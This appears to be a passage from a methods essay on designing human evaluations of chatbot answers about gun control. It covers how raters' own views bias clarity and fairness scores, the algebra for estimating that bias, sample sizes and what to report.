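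An overall score may not combine the separate scores sensibly, either. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that when LLM judges were given five criteria, their style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores, while their safety scores barely differed between most models. Cao and colleagues found that pairs of judges picked different winners 14.5 percent of the time even when they agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, with at least 20 attributes in each case. The company should therefore report the separate scores rather than rely on one overall question.

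These experiments may not carry over to people. A language model that receives a separate request has no access to its earlier scores, but a person who has just disagreed with an answer will remember disagreeing on the next screen. The closest equivalent to separate requests is to have different people answer each question, which multiplies the cost. A cheaper check is to randomize the order of the questions and see whether fairness scores change when the agreement question comes first.

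### Repeated items and reasons

Two weeks later, the company checks test-retest consistency by asking a random fifth of the raters to score the same answer about guns again. Another fifth scores the matching answer from the other side.

Raters also mark the sentence that most affected their score and explain why. Their explanations may be rationalizations, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests, but researchers can check them using matched answers, because most sentences appear in both versions. If opponents of stricter laws call a shared sentence unclear more often when the answer goes on to favour those laws, the sentence's wording can't be the cause.

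### What the change of side reveals

Suppose the average clarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, come out like this:

| Raters | Answers for stricter laws | Answers against stricter laws | Own side minus other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Opponents | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Let *d* be how much better written the answers for stricter laws are, and assume for now that both groups would perceive the same difference. If $b_S$ and $b_O$ are the average pull of agreement among supporters and opponents, then

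$$0.24 = 2b_S + d, \qquad 0.14 = 2b_O - d$$

Adding the equations removes *d*, and the average pull is

$$\frac{b_S + b_O}{2} = \frac{0.24 + 0.14}{4} = 0.095$$

A difference in quality between the answers therefore doesn't distort the average pull, as long as both groups perceive that difference equally. Random assignment justifies the calculation because it makes supporters who read an answer in favour the same kind of people, apart from chance, as supporters who read one against. A difference between their scores must then come from the answers.

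The average of all four scores is 0.625. Each group's opinion raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, so its effect cancels out in the average. The company can compare two chatbots by having each write both sides and comparing their averages. This measures how well the chatbots argue on request. A chatbot's usual answer has no matching opposite answer to average it with, so the company should report supporters' and opponents' scores for it separately.

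The company can't determine $b_S$ and $b_O$ individually without knowing *d*, because different combinations of the three values produce exactly the scores in the table. The answers for stricter laws may be 0.05 better, with agreement affecting both groups equally. Or the answers on both sides may be equally good, with a pull of 0.12 among supporters and 0.07 among opponents.

The company would also need a third, balanced version of the answer to tell whether raters reward agreement or punish disagreement. The groups may also have different tastes. If supporters tend to find arguments about public safety clearer and opponents tend to find arguments about rights clearer, the calculation counts that difference as pull. Using the same facts in each answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

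The second session helps with one more gap, which is how much the pull varies from person to person. Within each side, scores for a repeated answer change only through error, while scores for the opposite version also change through the rater's own $b_i$. Subtracting one variance from the other gives

$$\text{Var}(b_i) = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{change, opposite version}) - \text{Var}(\text{change, same version})}{4}$$

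If the changes have standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.20, the pull has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across raters. Since the average pull is 0.095, many raters would have almost no pull and others would have twice the average. The company still couldn't identify which raters had the stronger pull, because two scores per rater are too few.

The most useful test of the form is to compare *b* across the five statements. A large pull on "I agree with the position" is expected, because that statement asks for the rater's opinion. If the pull on clarity is nearly as large, the form has not separated opinion from quality. Subtracting each rater's agreement score from their clarity score is a poor substitute for this comparison, because a well-written answer may have persuaded the rater to agree.

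### How many raters

The number of raters depends on the smallest difference the company wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.3^2}{0.05^2} \approx 565$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, 0.05, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, 0.3. The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The design has four groups, so it needs about 2,260 people. A difference of 0.05 is a fifth of a step on a five-point scale, but it equals the gap between the best and worst default answers among raters on the conservative side in PARETO.

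Detecting larger differences takes far fewer raters. About 20 per group could detect a swing of 0.27, the size that PARETO found for approval. With five per group, the company could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.53, more than half the scale. Adjusting for leniency also reduces the number of raters needed, from 565 to about 424 if raters' scores for the bicycle answers correlate at 0.5 with their scores for the gun answers.

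### More raters or more answers

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers use one to five raters per item and that reliable results often require more than ten. With a fixed budget, adding items helps more if the aim is to match the majority's verdict, and adding raters per item helps more if the aim is to capture the range of opinion.

Two papers from the same group base their advice on simulations in which one model is worse than another by design, so a good evaluation should detect the difference. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for at least one measure on each of five datasets, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that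 even with 1,000 items, each item needed at least 25 raters when the measure was the average error. When the measure counted which model won on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also recommends rating more items. Rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. But the paper compared only one and two ratings per document, so it doesn't contradict evidence about ten or more.

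None of these studies estimated the pull of agreement, for which both numbers matter. The figure of 565 accounts for differences between raters but not between pairs of answers. Suppose the swing has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs. With five pairs, the choice of pairs adds a standard error of 0.045 to each group's average swing, compared with 0.018 from the raters. With 50 pairs, it adds only 0.014. Each answer would then have about 11 supporters and 11 opponents, enough for a good average across pairs but too few to judge any one pair. Even with 50 pairs, the chance of detecting an average swing of 0.05 within one group would fall from 80 to about 59 percent.

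The company could save money by having each person score several answers about guns, but it would have to account for this in the analysis, because ten scores from one harsh rater are not equivalent to scores from ten people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with toxicity labels in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Keeping batches of comments together with the people who had rated them raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. In their regression, Stray and colleagues allowed for similarity between scores from the same participant.

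### Considering the opposite and deliberating

Before raters score the answers, the company could also try to make them less likely to favor the ones they agree with. The best-known method comes from Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), who repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. They asked some students to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They asked others to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The first instruction removed the biased assimilation, but the second did not.

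An evaluation of AI answers could adapt the 1984 experiment's instruction by asking raters whether they would give the same score if similar reasoning had led to the opposite conclusion. Neither PARETO nor PRISM included such an instruction, so their results don't show whether it would work. The participants in the 1984 experiment were students reading research summaries, whereas crowdworkers in a hurry may ignore the instruction. Other raters may overcorrect by marking down answers they agree with.

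The company can test the instruction by giving it to a random half of the raters. Detecting a change of 0.05 in the average swing would take twice as many people, about 4,520, because the company would be comparing two differences. If the instruction works, raters' own views should affect their clarity and fairness scores less, but affect their "I agree with the position" scores as much as before. If both effects shrink, raters may just have become more cautious about using the ends of the scale.

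Deliberation is harder to justify. Raters from both sides could discuss an answer in small groups before scoring it, which might catch factual errors or misreadings that one person would miss. But discussion can also change people's views on gun control. Stray and colleagues cite work by James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, who study organized public deliberation, to support the point that learning facts about a policy's consequences can change people's values. The company would then be measuring how scores are affected by a position that some raters no longer held.

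Group members also influence one another's scores. If scores within discussion groups of ten correlate at 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many raters, or about 1,070 instead of 565 in each of the four groups. Participants in PARETO scored alone, so that dataset can't show whether discussion reduces the pull. A company that wants to try discussion should collect private scores before it and a second set afterward, report both, and use the private scores to estimate *b*.

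### What to report

Readers need enough information to tell whose judgement the scores represent and whether a different rule would have changed the result. The examples in this table are invented, except for the figures taken from the design.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who rated | 2,260 American adults, half supporting stricter gun laws and half opposing them, by their replies a week earlier; 31 others excluded for nonsensical comments |
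| Topic acceptance | 22% of supporters and 27% of opponents thought a chatbot should not argue for one side on request |
| Instruction | The exact wording of every question, with no written standard for fairness |
| Answers | All 50 pairs, published in full, with one answer about guns per rater |
| Scores by group | Clarity: supporters 0.74 and 0.50, opponents 0.56 and 0.70, for answers in favour and against |
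| Pull of agreement | 0.095 for clarity and 0.31 for personal agreement, with margins of error |
| Consistency | 84% of repeated scores within one step of the first, after two weeks |
| Rule for combining scores | Equal weight for supporters and opponents, chosen before the first rating |

If a language model did any of the rating, the report should also name the exact version and the date. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found that the newer version scored more harshly or more leniently in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. An evaluator who changed versions halfway through could mistake a shift of that size for a change in the chatbot.
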